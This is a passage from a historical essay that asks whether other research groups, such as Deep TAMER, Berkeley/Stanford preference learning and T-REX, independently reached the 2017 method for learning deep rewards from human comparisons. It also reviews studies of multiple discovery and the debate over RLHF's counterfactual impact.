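Deep TAMER shares no author with the 2017 paper, and none of its authors is among the nine people the 2017 group thanked for reading drafts. The two designs also share no numbers distinctive enough to suggest copying, and they differ in image size, number of frames, network and loss. The only software link is OpenAI Gym, a widely used public collection of test environments.

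The published 2017 paper is harder to rule out as an influence. In the January 2018 version of *Deep TAMER*, Warnell and colleagues call the 2017 work similar to theirs and list two differences. The 2017 method needs a simulator running in the background while the human gives feedback, which a real robot may not have. It also needs millions of steps on powerful hardware, whereas Deep TAMER runs on an ordinary laptop. The difference in computation is large, but the difference in simulator use is smaller than it sounds, because Deep TAMER's autoencoder also learned from simulated play before the human gave feedback. The passage doesn't show when the team first read the 2017 paper.

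No public record shows whether the work began before 12 June 2017. Stone told Conant that the project owed much to having Warnell, an Army employee, embedded in his Austin laboratory. The Army opened its Austin branch in April 2017, according to an Army Research Laboratory report, so the collaboration may have begun a little before the 2017 paper came out. But Conant gives no starting date, and three months would have been enough for a small team to adapt an existing method and run fourteen short training sessions.

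The method's origins are better evidence than these dates. The rating model, the treatment of delays and the choice of the highest-rated action all come from TAMER. Knox and Stone had named multi-layer neural networks as a suitable kind of model in 2009. The remaining step was to get such a network to learn from screen images, and DeepMind's Atari agents had shown years before how to do that for ordinary RL. The team therefore didn't need the 2017 paper to think of Deep TAMER, although the paper could have influenced when they did the work or their choice of an Atari game. TAMER's influence on the 2017 paper is easier to document, because Christiano and colleagues cite TAMER as earlier work that learned a reward function in much simpler settings.

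Deep TAMER, however, matched only part of the 2017 result. It used human ratings instead of comparisons. It collected feedback while the agent learned, but TAMER had done so since 2008. Its network predicted human judgements from raw images, which was the new step in 2017, but human feedback trained only the last layers. Its output also isn't a reward in the 2017 sense. Ibarz and colleagues describe Deep TAMER as training the policy directly instead of a reward function, and Zhang and colleagues interpret a TAMER rating as an estimate of long-term value. The team tested Deep TAMER on one Atari game, which was not among the 2017 paper's seven, and on no MuJoCo robots.

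Deep TAMER is therefore parallel work on a different method. Its evidence from human trainers is in one respect better than the 2017 paper's, because nine people each trained an agent on the same game and all nine agents learned to play it reasonably well.

### Advice in a Minecraft-like maze

A second paper from September 2017, *Explore, Exploit or Listen*, is less similar to the 2017 result. In it, Lin, Harrison and colleagues (2017) of the Georgia Institute of Technology studied advice about which action to take next. Their agent searched for an object in a maze, seeing only first-person images from a copy of the game Minecraft. It received a reward of −1 for every step and 100 for picking up the object.

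A deep Q-network learned from this reward in the usual way. At each step, a separate part of the program decided whether the agent should act at random, follow the network or follow the adviser. The probability of asking for advice depended on the network's current loss $l$ and the highest loss so far:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(l/l_{\max})}$$

The agent always requests advice when the loss is at its highest, and about 30% of the time when the loss has fallen to a hundredth of that level. A further check makes the agent rely less on an adviser who often disagrees with the network.

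With perfect advice, the agent found the best route through a difficult maze faster and more reliably than a deep Q-network alone. In an easy maze, advice made no difference. When half of the advice was wrong, the agent still did about as well as the network alone. The check for disagreement worked less well and seemed to cancel the benefit of advice as the advice became less accurate.

All the advice came from a program that knew the best action in every position. Ibarz and colleagues cite the work as deep RL from human feedback, but no human gave feedback in these experiments. Random errors are also a poor imitation of human errors. Lin and colleagues partly recognised this when they noted that their program might repeatedly advise walking into a wall.

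Lin and colleagues' paper has no author in common with the 2017 paper, and they trace their approach mainly to a 2013 method for combining human feedback with RL. They cite the 2017 paper several times, compare its interface with their own and suggest combining the two methods, so they clearly knew it before they finished. As with Deep TAMER, there is no evidence of when the work began. Even if they had started long before June 2017, they would not have been close to finding the 2017 method, because their agent kept the game's reward, learned no model of human judgement and used no comparisons.

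## Stanford's separate line of learning from comparisons

Deep TAMER learned from ratings, but another group began using comparisons at about the same time as OpenAI and DeepMind. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) taught a simulated car how people want it to drive by asking them to choose between two short manoeuvres at a time. Two follow-up papers came from Stanford University, where Dorsa Sadigh had become a professor. This line of work has the best claim to independence from OpenAI and DeepMind's 2017 paper, because Sadigh and colleagues almost certainly submitted their first paper months before that one appeared.

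### A Berkeley paper from early 2017

This line of work began at the University of California, Berkeley. Sadigh was finishing a doctorate there under two co-authors, Sanjit Seshia and Shankar Sastry, and the fourth author, Anca Dragan, sat on the thesis committee. According to a biography in MIT CSAIL's *EECS Special Seminar*, Sadigh received the doctorate in 2017 and joined Stanford afterwards.

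The four published the paper in July 2017 at Robotics: Science and Systems (RSS), a yearly conference. According to ConfIDent's *RSS 2017* (2022), an entry in a directory of academic conferences, submissions closed on 30 January 2017, nineteen weeks before the 2017 paper came out. The entry wrongly puts the conference in June, so its dates need a second source. RSS's 2018 *Call for Papers* listed a submission deadline of 1 February and decisions by 23 April, which makes a January deadline plausible for 2017. The Berkeley group could revise its text before July, but it must have had the method by winter.

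There is also little sign of private contact. None of the four is among the nine people the 2017 group thanked for reading drafts. Sadigh's doctoral thesis, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (August 2017), presents the work again in a full chapter and thanks dozens of people, none of them an author of the 2017 paper. The thesis doesn't cite that paper. It does cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei, Christiano and others, so Sadigh knew something of the OpenAI team's interests, but the citation doesn't show any knowledge of the new method.

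Both groups drew on the same older literature. Sadigh and colleagues say they build on label ranking, in which a program learns to rank options from judgements on pairs. The thesis cites *APRIL*, one of the two Paris-Sud papers behind the 2017 method, and the later Stanford papers also cite the Oregon State work. The form of the reward came from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's reward function from demonstrations.

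The Berkeley group wanted an alternative to demonstrations because people find it hard to steer a robot arm with many joints. Driving demonstrations also show only how people drive, which may differ from how they want to be driven.

### A distribution over weights

The reward in the Berkeley method is a weighted sum. Researchers first choose features of a clip $\xi$, such as the car's speed or its distance from other cars, and write a formula for each. If $\Phi_i(\xi)$ is the total of feature $i$ over the clip, the reward is

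$$R(\xi) = w_1\Phi_1(\xi) + w_2\Phi_2(\xi) + \dots + w_k\Phi_k(\xi)$$

Only the weights $w$ are unknown. The program starts by treating every set of weights with a length of at most 1 as equally likely, and each answer from a person changes these probabilities. The chance that the person prefers clip A to clip B depends on the difference between the two rewards, $d = R(A) - R(B)$, through the same Bradley–Terry formula as in the 2017 paper. For speed, the program uses a simpler function with a similar shape. If the person picks A, it multiplies the probability of each set of weights by

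$$\min(1,\, e^{d})$$

and if the person picks B, it uses $e^{-d}$ instead. Weights that predicted the answer keep their probability, and the others lose some or nearly all of it. Sadigh and colleagues call the total loss the volume removed.

The program chooses its next question to remove as much volume as possible. Since the answer isn't known in advance, the program calculates how much volume each of the two possible answers would remove, and looks for the question where the smaller of these two amounts is largest.

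Suppose the program scores driving on two features, speed and distance from the car ahead, and considers only four sets of weights, each with a probability of 25%. It could ask about a pair in which clip A is 2 units higher than clip B on speed and 2 units lower on distance. The reward differences under the four sets of weights are 2, 0.4, −0.4 and −2, and either answer removes 30% of the volume. It could also ask about a pair in which clip A is better on both features. Everyone would pick A, and that answer removes nothing, so the program asks the first question.

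If the person picks the cautious clip B, asking the same question again would guarantee a removal of only 12%. A better question now is one where clip A gains 3 units of speed but loses 1 unit of distance, which guarantees a removal of 23%. Suppose the person accepts this trade and picks A.

| Weights (speed, distance) | At the start | After the first answer | After the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
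| 1, 0 | 25% | 5% | 6% |
| 0.8, 0.6 | 25% | 24% | 31% |
| 0.6, 0.8 | 25% | 36% | 46% |
| 0, 1 | 25% | 36% | 17% |

The person apparently cares about both features, and somewhat more about distance. The real program uses a large random sample of weights instead of four.

The simpler function also keeps the program from asking the person to compare a clip with itself. Under the exact formula, the ideal question is one the person is equally likely to answer either way. Two identical clips meet that condition perfectly, but the answer teaches the program nothing. Under the simpler function, identical clips remove no volume.

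The Berkeley program also creates its clips from scratch, using a mathematical model of how cars move to search over the starting positions, the other car's actions and the two manoeuvres. The 2017 program could only choose among clips that its agent had already produced. Using this model let the Berkeley group prove a guarantee. If sampling and search introduce no errors, asking $\ln(1/\epsilon)$ times as many questions as the best possible strategy removes at least $1-\epsilon$ times as much volume as that strategy. Guaranteeing at least 95% as much volume therefore takes about three times as many questions.

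### The driving experiments

The test used a simulated road with one other car. The two clips in each question started with the cars in the same positions, and the other car moved the same way in both. Five features described the driving: closeness to the edge of the road, keeping within a lane, speed, heading and closeness to the other car.

In the main experiment, a program with hidden weights answered the questions. The researchers measured the average cosine of the angle between the learned and hidden weights, which is 0 at the start and 1 when the learned weights point in the right direction. After 200 questions, the learned weights were close to the hidden ones. The method did better than one that didn't optimise its questions (t = 122) and one that picked them from a fixed sample (t = 35), on 2,000 paired measurements. The t statistics overstate the certainty, since measurements from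 the same run aren't independent, and they don't give the size of the improvement.

In the study with people, each person answered ten questions, which adjusted a distribution the researchers had prepared in advance. The participants then rated the resulting driving on a seven-point scale, along with driving based on slightly and heavily altered weights. They preferred the driving from their learned weights. But most of them ended up with nearly the same weights, so the study didn't show that the method could capture individual taste. Sadigh attributes this similarity to the limited features and the simulator. The shared starting point and the small number of questions probably contributed too.

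Once the program in these experiments had the weights, it calculated the best manoeuvre from its model of the cars rather than learning by trial and error. Like the 2017 paper, the Berkeley paper uses comparisons, but it has no deep reward model and no results on Atari or MuJoCo. It only loosely matches the 2017 paper's collection of comparisons during training. The program chose each question based on earlier answers, but people did not judge new behaviour from an agent as it improved.

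### Batches of questions and the first MuJoCo tasks

In October 2018, Bıyık and Sadigh reported in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* that the original method took between 79 and 189 seconds to compose each question from scratch, depending on the task. A person answering 150 questions about the slowest task would have spent nearly eight hours waiting.

Their solution was to prepare ten questions at a time. The program samples 500,000 pairs of clips in advance and finds the 200 that look most informative. Many of these questions are nearly identical, so in the best version the program repeatedly takes the two most similar and discards the less informative one, until ten remain. This cut the average time to between four and six seconds per question. However, the program can't use the answer to one question when choosing the others in the same batch.

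In 2017 the Berkeley group argued that composing questions from scratch was better than choosing them from a sample. In 2018 the new method chose from a much larger sample and did better than the original method on two of the five main tasks. Bıyık and Sadigh suspect that the original method's search settled on mediocre questions.

These five tasks were the driving simulator, a lunar lander, the car on the hill that *APRIL* had also used, a swimming robot and a robot that tosses a ball at baskets. The last two run on MuJoCo, and the swimmer was one of the 2017 group's eight robots. Christiano and colleagues measured how well their robot swam. Bıyık and Sadigh instead described its movement with three features (horizontal distance, vertical distance and total distance travelled), drew random weights for them and measured how well the program recovered those weights, which it could do perfectly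 without any robot learning to swim.

Ten people also answered questions about driving and tossing. About 70 answers were enough for safe and sensible driving when the car only had to steer, and about 100 for reasonable tossing. This time the learned weights differed between people. Three participants aimed for a different basket from the rest. One driver preferred a collision to leaving the road, and another regarded some collisions as near misses.

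By this time the group knew the 2017 paper. Bıyık and Sadigh cite it as an example of choosing questions by the variance of reward estimates, and object that deep RL can increase the number of questions needed. They cite it again, beside the Berkeley paper, for the idea that people's answers are noisy. They also cite the 2016 paper that Leike and Owain Evans co-wrote. Nothing in the 2018 method seems to come from the 2017 paper, since the weighted sum, the distribution and the volume removal all came from Berkeley. But the group's later advances can't count as discoveries made without knowing about OpenAI and DeepMind's work.

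### Demonstrations first, then comparisons

*Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) is a candidate match for the 2018 Atari paper, which had also combined demonstrations with comparisons. It addressed a weakness in the group's own line of work. A program that starts with all weights equally likely needs many comparisons to find the right region, though it then narrows down the answer quickly. Demonstrations can find that region faster but are less accurate, especially when a person has to steer a robot arm from a keyboard. The group therefore used demonstrations to set the starting distribution and comparisons to refine it.

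Each demonstration $\xi_D$ multiplies the probability of a set of weights by

$$e^{\,\beta\, w\cdot\Phi(\xi_D)}$$

where $\beta$ expresses how far the researchers trust the demonstrator. They set it to 0.1, compared with 5 for the corresponding constant in their model of comparisons. In the example with two features, suppose someone demonstrates a drive that totals 2 for speed and 6 for distance. The four probabilities move from 25% each to 19%, 26%, 28% and 28%. The demonstration makes the weights that care only about speed less likely but hardly separates the others, so the comparisons still have most of the work to do.

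In simulations with programs standing in for users, the method needed ten questions after one demonstration to reach an accuracy that, without any, took 30 on the driving task, 35 on the lunar lander and 20 on a simulated robot arm, which again ran on MuJoCo. On the arm, three demonstrations worked better than none but worse than one, because good demonstrations were harder to produce there and poor ones concentrated the distribution in the wrong place.

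Palan and colleagues also tried a version in which the person ranked the demonstration alongside two new clips, and the winner replaced the demonstration in the next question. This helped most when the original demonstration was poor. In the 2018 Atari paper, the demonstration was always automatically labeled as better than the agent's early play.

Fifteen people then trained a physical robot arm to reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle and staying low. Each trained it once with five demonstrations alone and once with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. The researchers used each learned reward to train a controller in simulation with a standard deep RL algorithm and ran the result on the real arm. The participants significantly preferred the robot that had also learned from comparisons (p = 0.02). Many of the robots trained on demonstrations alone never tried to reach the goal, because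 the learned reward gave too much weight to avoiding the obstacle.

The participants did not find the combined system easier to use, and several complained of waiting about 45 seconds for each question. The study had no group that used comparisons alone, so the only evidence that a demonstration reduces the number of questions needed comes from the simulations.

### Whether Stanford reached the combination separately

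Palan and colleagues cite the 2018 Atari paper as recent work that also combines demonstrations with comparisons, and call their own method "structurally distinct". The description is fair, because the Atari agents imitated the demonstrations, whereas the Stanford method used them only to adjust the probabilities of different rewards. The Atari group also trained one reward model on the answers of several contractors, while the Stanford group wanted to learn a separate reward for each user from about 30 minutes of that person's time.

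The Stanford design was separate, but the dates don't show whether the idea was too. The Stanford paper came out in June 2019, seven months after the Atari paper. If RSS kept to its usual calendar, the group submitted it around the start of February, within about three months of the Atari paper. That is little time to develop a method and run a study on a physical robot, so the project may well have begun before the Atari paper came out. Nick Landolfi, the second author, had already worked with Sadigh at Berkeley, according to the thesis acknowledgements. However, the Stanford paper gives no starting date, and its authors had read the Atari paper before they finished.

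The absence of the 2017 paper from Sadigh's thesis is weak evidence that Sadigh hadn't read it. Palan and colleagues don't cite it either, although Sadigh had cited it in the batch paper eight months earlier. It appears again in the references of *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), a later paper on the same combination. The conference deadline is much better evidence, because it doesn't depend on what the group chose to cite.

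### How much the hand-chosen features matter

Before anyone compared a clip, the Berkeley and Stanford researchers told the program that lanes, speed, heading and collisions matter. People's answers only determined how much each one counted. A sceptic could object that the researchers had therefore specified most of what the program needed to learn. Their choice of features explains why dozens of answers were enough when the 2017 group needed hundreds or thousands.

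A method that learns a weighted sum of features couldn't reproduce OpenAI's hand-written backflip reward from the individual quantities in it, because that reward multiplied several of them together. Someone would have to supply the product as a feature, which means writing nearly the whole reward function. For Atari the problem is worse, because a feature such as "the submarine is running out of air" would first have to be extracted from raw pixels.

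The objection is weaker for the standard MuJoCo tasks. The true rewards there are second-degree polynomials, so a weighted sum could represent them if the features included every input and every product of two inputs. A robot with ten inputs would need 65 features. The Berkeley method could learn 65 weights, but it would need many more answers than it does for five. Nobody in this group reported trying.

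The features don't count against the match, because they have no bearing on where the comparisons came from. Sadigh and colleagues chose comparisons over demonstrations and scores for much the same reasons as the 2017 group, turned them into rewards with the same formula, and submitted their paper before the 2017 paper was public. If OpenAI and DeepMind had never worked on the problem, people would still have been training machines by choosing between clips in 2017. The Berkeley paper is independent of the 2017 group on this part of the result, but it isn't a fresh discovery, since both groups had learned from the same predecessors.

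It is much harder to argue that the same researchers would soon have added a deep reward model. Bıyık and Sadigh named hand-chosen features as a limitation and planned to learn the reward directly from clips, but by then they had the 2017 paper as an example. Deep networks also suited the researchers' priorities poorly, because they wanted to ask each person as few questions as possible. Palan and colleagues called approaches like the Atari group's impractical for physical robots, where human data is expensive. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020), by Bıyık, Sadigh and two colleagues, replaced the weighted sum with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that can fit curved relationships from little data.

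## How long outside groups took, and what the delay can show

A group interested in imitation, not the Stanford group, took up the deep reward model. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) trained deep networks on rankings of recorded behaviour and used the learned rewards to teach agents on both Atari and MuJoCo, with an algorithm they called T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward EXtrapolation). Three of them worked at the University of Texas at Austin and the fourth at Preferred Networks, a Japanese company. Daniel Brown, the first author, is not the Tom Brown who co-wrote the 2017 paper. The group posted its paper, *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, in April 2019, about 22 months after the 2017 paper.

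T-REX seems to be the first work from outside OpenAI and DeepMind to combine a deep reward model, comparisons or rankings, and both test beds. Rahtz had covered only Atari, and Bıyık and Sadigh had used weighted sums rather than a deep reward model. In a September 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues named only the 2017 and 2018 papers as deep RL versions of learning from preferences. But they also left T-REX out of that part of the survey, even though it came from their own university, so they could easily have missed a less prominent paper.

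### Learning from twelve ranked recordings

T-REX addresses two weaknesses of inverse reinforcement learning. Most such methods look for a reward that makes the demonstrator's behaviour nearly optimal, so an agent that learns from a poor player tends to play poorly. They also have trouble ruling out useless rewards, such as one that gives every action zero and so makes any demonstration optimal. Ranking one demonstration above another rules out that reward, because it gives both the same total.

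For each Atari game, the group used 12 recordings ordered from worst to best. A ranking of $n$ recordings contains

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

comparisons, or 66 for 12 recordings. This is far too few to train a deep network on, so the program cuts the recordings into clips. It picks two recordings, takes a clip of 50 to 100 observations from each, and labels the clip from the higher-ranked recording as better. In this way it makes 6,000 labelled pairs, about 91 for each comparison in the ranking.

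Many of these labels are wrong. If the weaker player scores during a clip and the stronger player doesn't, the program still marks the stronger player's clip as better. The method relies on such errors averaging out over thousands of pairs. The group also got better results when the clip from the better recording started no earlier in the game than the other clip. This biases the network toward giving more reward as a game progresses.

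The network then learns from the labelled pairs with the same formula as in 2017, but without ties or an allowance for random answers. After that, the reward model stays fixed while an agent trains on its output for 50 million frames, without any new labels.

### How well it worked

The group tested T-REX on three of the 2017 robots, using recordings from the early training of an agent that learned from the true reward. With the weakest set of recordings, the cheetah ran a distance of 46.9, compared with 12.5 in the best recording. With the strongest set, it ran 143.4, compared with 89.9 in the best recording and 199.1 for an agent trained on the true reward. The hopping robot nearly matched an agent trained on the true reward, at 15.8 against 15.9. The four-legged ant covered only 7.3, compared with 54.6 in the best recording. The robots also received the simulator's standard penalty for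 effort, which is part of the true reward, but that penalty alone didn't make them move forward.

The Atari tests covered all seven games from the 2017 paper, plus Hero. The table also includes the scores that Ibarz and colleagues reached with demonstrations, comparisons and automatic labels.

| Game | Best recording | T-REX, true ranking | T-REX, human ranking | Accuracy of human ranking | 2018 agents |
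|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 3,457 | 63% | 4,100 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 253 | 88% | 85 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0 | 59% | 1,200 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 3 | 78% | 35,000 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −13 | 80% | 19 |
| Qbert | 800 | 32,346 | 66,082 | 76% | 14,000 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 655 | 80% | 500 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 1,005 | 85% | not tested |

With the true ranking, T-REX outscored the best recording on seven of the eight games. The recordings showed poor play, however, so outscoring them was much easier than playing well. The T-REX scores are also the best of three runs, whereas the 2018 scores are averages.

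The highest score is weak evidence that the reward model was accurate. On Qbert, the learned reward tracked the true score poorly. The agent did well because it repeatedly lured an enemy off the edge of the board, a trick that none of the recordings contained.

T-REX's failures resemble those in the earlier papers. On Pong, the agent learned to play long games that it neither won nor lost by much, like the 2017 agent whose reward model was trained only on early play. It scored nothing on Hero, one of the three games on which the 2018 group's frozen reward models failed badly. T-REX collects no comparisons while the agent learns, so it can't correct such mistakes. Its success on the other games suggests that a fixed reward model can be good enough when the recordings already show a range of skill.

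The human rankings are the most useful part of the evidence. The group asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to compare pairs of recordings. It collected six answers for each pair and used the most common one. Although these rankings contained many mistakes, T-REX beat the best recording on five games. It failed completely on Enduro, where the workers were least accurate. The 2018 group had used human comparisons only for agents that also imitated an expert. The T-REX results therefore give some outside support to the claim that ordinary people can teach an agent Atari games by choosing between videos, although the workers judged whole recordings rather than short clips.

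The group also tried recordings of novice human players, ranked by their true scores. The agent scored 20,000 on Video Pinball, compared with 4,210 for the best novice. It also beat the best novice on Qbert and Space Invaders, but it did worse on Ms Pacman and scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge.

### What T-REX took from the two labs

Brown and colleagues say their work builds on the 2017 paper. They cite it and the 2018 paper as evidence that the loss works for training neural networks, and they describe their Atari reward network as similar to the 2018 design. The layer sizes and settings they list all date back to 2017. The RL algorithm and its code also came from OpenAI.

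The implementation and the evidence were largely independent of the earlier work, although the idea was not. The group wrote its own program for learning rewards, made its own recordings and recruited its own judges. It also had a reason to look for faults in the earlier work, because it was presenting T-REX as an improvement.

An appendix compares T-REX with the 2018 agents. By the group's count, T-REX beat its best demonstration on seven of eight games, and the 2018 agents beat theirs on only three of nine. This measure heavily favours T-REX, because the 2018 demonstrations came from an expert and were on average 38 times better than T-REX's. On the seven games that both groups tested, the 2018 agents scored higher on four and T-REX on three.

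T-REX needed far fewer human judgements. The group contrasts its 66 comparisons with 3,400 for the 2018 agents, although the 2018 scores it quotes match those for the full 6,800 comparisons. But comparing two whole games takes much longer than comparing two clips of less than two seconds, so T-REX saves less human time than these numbers suggest.

### What the 22 months measure

The 22-month delay measures how long readers of the 2017 paper took to publish something of similar scope. It doesn't show that the rest of the field was 22 months behind OpenAI and DeepMind, because without the paper, outside groups could have needed much more or much less time.

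It could be longer because the Austin group started with a loss that was known to work, a network design and evidence that the approach could succeed on Atari. That evidence was valuable because other ways of learning rewards were failing on Atari. Brown and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Tucker, Gleave and Russell, who tried leading methods of inverse reinforcement learning on Atari without success, even with nearly optimal demonstrations and a lot of tuning. A group without the 2017 paper might have concluded from such failures that learning rewards from screen images was not yet practical.

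It could also be shorter, because publication removes the incentive to make a discovery again. In *How common is independent discovery?*, a research review, Clancy points out that the people most capable of rediscovering something are also likely to hear about it and then work on something else. Suppose a university group had planned in May 2017 to train a deep reward model from comparisons and would have finished by December. In June its members read the 2017 paper. They might drop the project, or add a new feature and cite the paper as their starting point. Either way, the public record would not show an independent discovery six months after the first.

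Hill and Stein's study of structural biologists, which Clancy summarises, found that teams who had finished their work before a rival published usually still published their own, and received only about 20% fewer citations. The penalty grew with the gap between the two publications. A team close to finishing in June 2017 therefore had good reason to hurry, while a team that had barely started would have done better to build on the published method.

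Evidence from patents suggests that early disclosure prevents some duplication. In 2000 the US patent office began to publish most applications after 18 months instead of waiting until it granted a patent. According to Lück and colleagues, whose work Clancy also reviews, the change led to 5% to 15% fewer later applications that overlapped with pending ones. Machine-learning researchers had no such wait for the 2017 group's paper, because the group posted it online in June 2017.

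The informative cases are therefore projects that were already under way. Sadigh and colleagues at Berkeley, for example, had submitted their paper months earlier, so their work on comparisons was independent. No similar case is known for the deep reward model, but projects that researchers abandoned in the summer of 2017 would have left little trace.

### How historians and economists establish independence

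The sociologist Robert Merton called discoveries that several people make independently "multiples". *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (Merton, 1963) applies the term both to simultaneous discoveries and to later ones made without knowledge of the first. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas had listed about 150 examples in 1922, including the invention of calculus by Newton and Leibniz.

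Merton had gone further in a 1961 essay. *Classics in Historiography of Science*, a University of Turku blog post, quotes its central hypothesis that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", even those that only one person seems to have made. One of Merton's examples was Henry Cavendish, who left many discoveries unpublished when he died. Others later made the same discoveries without knowing of his work. This is unusually good evidence because publication could not have influenced them. The 2017 group published its work, so its case can't provide evidence of this kind.

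Merton explained discoveries with only one known author by arguing that publication had forestalled the others. The historian John Hedley Brooke considers this one of Merton's more plausible arguments, because scientists who race to publish evidently expect someone else to get there. But the explanation fits any discovery equally well, since it counts the discovery as a multiple if a second discoverer appears and credits publication with stopping the others if nobody does. Applied to the 2017 paper, it would make independent discovery certain without any evidence about who else was working on the problem.

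Economists have therefore looked for records that date from before publication. Structural biologists deposit their models of proteins in a shared database, where the models usually stay confidential until the paper comes out. Hill and Stein used these deposits to find that, for 2.9% of proteins, teams had worked on the same protein without seeing each other's results. US patent law once provided a similar record. Until 2013 patents went to the first inventor, so when two applications claimed the same invention, officials had to establish when each inventor had made it. Clancy calculates that such disputes affected only about 0.02% of successful applications.

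Machine learning has no equivalent archive. Rejected conference submissions often stay private, and researchers often make their code repositories public only when they publish.

Another approach uses only published papers. Michaël Bikard of the business school INSEAD studies "idea twins", pairs of papers that share credit for one discovery. His article *Idea Twins* presents an automatic way to find them in medical and biological research. When later authors regularly cite two papers next to each other, they probably regard the two as sources of the same idea. The method found 10,927 pairs. Bikard's *Innovation Plucked from the Zeitgeist*, published by INSEAD Knowledge, lists four ways to measure how close a pair is: how often other papers cite the two together, how similar their texts are, how many months separate them, and whether a journal printed them back to back.

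The 2017 and 2018 papers show why a match on citations needs further checking. Brown and colleagues cite the two side by side as proof that the loss works, and Zhang and colleagues cite them side by side as the deep versions of preference learning. The texts are also very similar. Someone who looked only at citations and text could take the papers for independent discoveries of the same idea, although they share three authors and the second openly continues the first. The seventeen-month gap would be a reason for doubt, but only the author lists and acknowledgements show how the papers are connected.

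A recent study takes this approach to a much larger scale, with an even looser idea of independence. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, tested Merton's claim with citation data from more than 40 million articles. They looked for papers that later authors cite instead of the older work they built on. For each paper, they calculated

$$D = \frac{N_i - N_j}{N_i + N_j + N_k}$$

Here $N_i$ is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, $N_j$ the number that cite both, and $N_k$ the number that cite only the references. If 100 later papers cite the paper alone, 30 cite both and 170 cite only the references, $D$ is 70/300, or 0.23, just above the 0.2 threshold Li and colleagues used to identify breakthroughs. They then treated breakthroughs with the same most-cited reference as multiple versions of one discovery.

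Merton's mathematical model assumed that each discoverer succeeds by chance, independently of the others, so very large groups of discoverers should be extremely rare. Li and colleagues found far more large groups than the model predicts, but they still support Merton's conclusion that breakthroughs are inevitable. However, their method groups papers because they build on the same earlier work. Papers that grew out of the 2017 paper could form such a group, which would show that the paper was fruitful but not that anyone could have done without it. Li and colleagues also accept that funding, infrastructure and collaboration affect when a breakthrough happens, and the date is what is in doubt here.

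### The odds of a second discoverer

Clancy uses the rates from such studies to estimate how soon someone else would make a discovery if the first team gave up. Several studies of academic research suggest that a project has a 2% to 3% chance of being overtaken. If a project takes a year and the annual chance $p$ stays constant, the chance that someone else publishes the idea within $t$ years is

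$$1 - (1-p)^t$$

Clancy suggests trying 10% a year for important ideas. The table applies the three rates to the 22 months before T-REX and to Clancy's twenty-year period.

| Annual chance of rediscovery | Within 22 months | Within 20 years | Time until the odds are even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 33% | 34 years |
| 3% | 5% | 46% | 23 years |
| 10% | 18% | 88% | 6.6 years |

A 50% chance within 22 months would require an annual chance of about 31%. These figures are a rough guide, because they come mostly from the natural sciences, and deep learning was moving unusually fast in 2017. They do show that a discovery that is almost certain to come eventually can still be unlikely soon.

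Countries cut off from each other provide a different kind of evidence. During the First World War, scientists on each side lost most of their access to the other side's journals. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, whose work Clancy reviews, found that the topics of the two sides' papers grew less similar each year. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed subfields that American mathematicians rarely worked on. Clancy cautions that the most important results may still have appeared on both sides.

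An idea is much more likely to be rediscovered if people can see in advance that it matters. Many more teams work on protein structures that look likely to be highly cited. Clancy thinks the most fragile discoveries are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, because few people are looking for them.

Similarly, in Merton's account of multiples, discoveries become nearly inevitable when the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough researchers turn their attention to the problem. The knowledge and tools existed in 2017, since the formula was from 1952, the comparison loop was at least five years old, and deep RL on Atari was well established. It is much less clear that enough researchers were paying attention. Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper, recalls in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that most machine-learning researchers he had spoken to before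 2017 expected human judgements to be too expensive to train on. If that was the general view, few people would have tried.

### The dispute over who else would have done it

Christiano wrote the post two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, in response to people who thought work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) had sped up dangerous progress in AI. If others would soon have done the same work, the first group deserves less of the blame and less of the credit. The comments under the post contain a long argument about this, in which Christiano's main critic is probably the "Oliver" he mentions in a footnote.

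The critic attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF and doubted that another lab would have supplied it. GPT-3, the language model on which ChatGPT's predecessors were based, had been available for some time, yet no other lab working to make AI more capable had set up its own RLHF training. The critic named one exception, Anthropic, but discounted it because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is an author of the 2017 paper.

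Christiano said RLHF was "definitely going to be done sooner or later". He thought that if the first group hadn't worked on it before it mattered commercially, someone else would have done so once it did. His main example was John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT. Schulman specialised in RL and had moved to language models after GPT-3's success, and Christiano thought Schulman would have arrived at RLHF or something equally good. If RLHF had not been developed, Christiano thought, cruder methods would most likely have worked just as well.

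The critic found this example unconvincing because Schulman also cared about safety, and might have stayed away from RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it would speed up commercial AI. The critic thought RLHF teams at organisations with no close ties to Christiano's circle would be better evidence. Christiano doubted that Schulman would have given up RLHF, because Schulman wanted to build useful things.

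The critic later cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, which had behaved erratically in public, as an example of what a company gets without RLHF. This relied on another writer's guess about how Microsoft had trained it. A reply in the thread blamed careless training instead, since other models trained without RLHF didn't repeat themselves as Sydney did. The example therefore doesn't show whether a company without RLHF would have had to invent it.

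### What carries over to 2017

The critic's standard is sensible but too weak for the 2017 case. It excludes teams that share people with the first group, but not teams that had read the first group's work. The Austin group would pass, since none of its members came from OpenAI or DeepMind, yet it took its loss function from the 2017 paper. By the time language models became commercially important, anyone could read how the method worked. If a hundred unconnected companies used RLHF, that would show it was useful and easy to adopt, but it would be very little evidence of whether they could have thought of it themselves.

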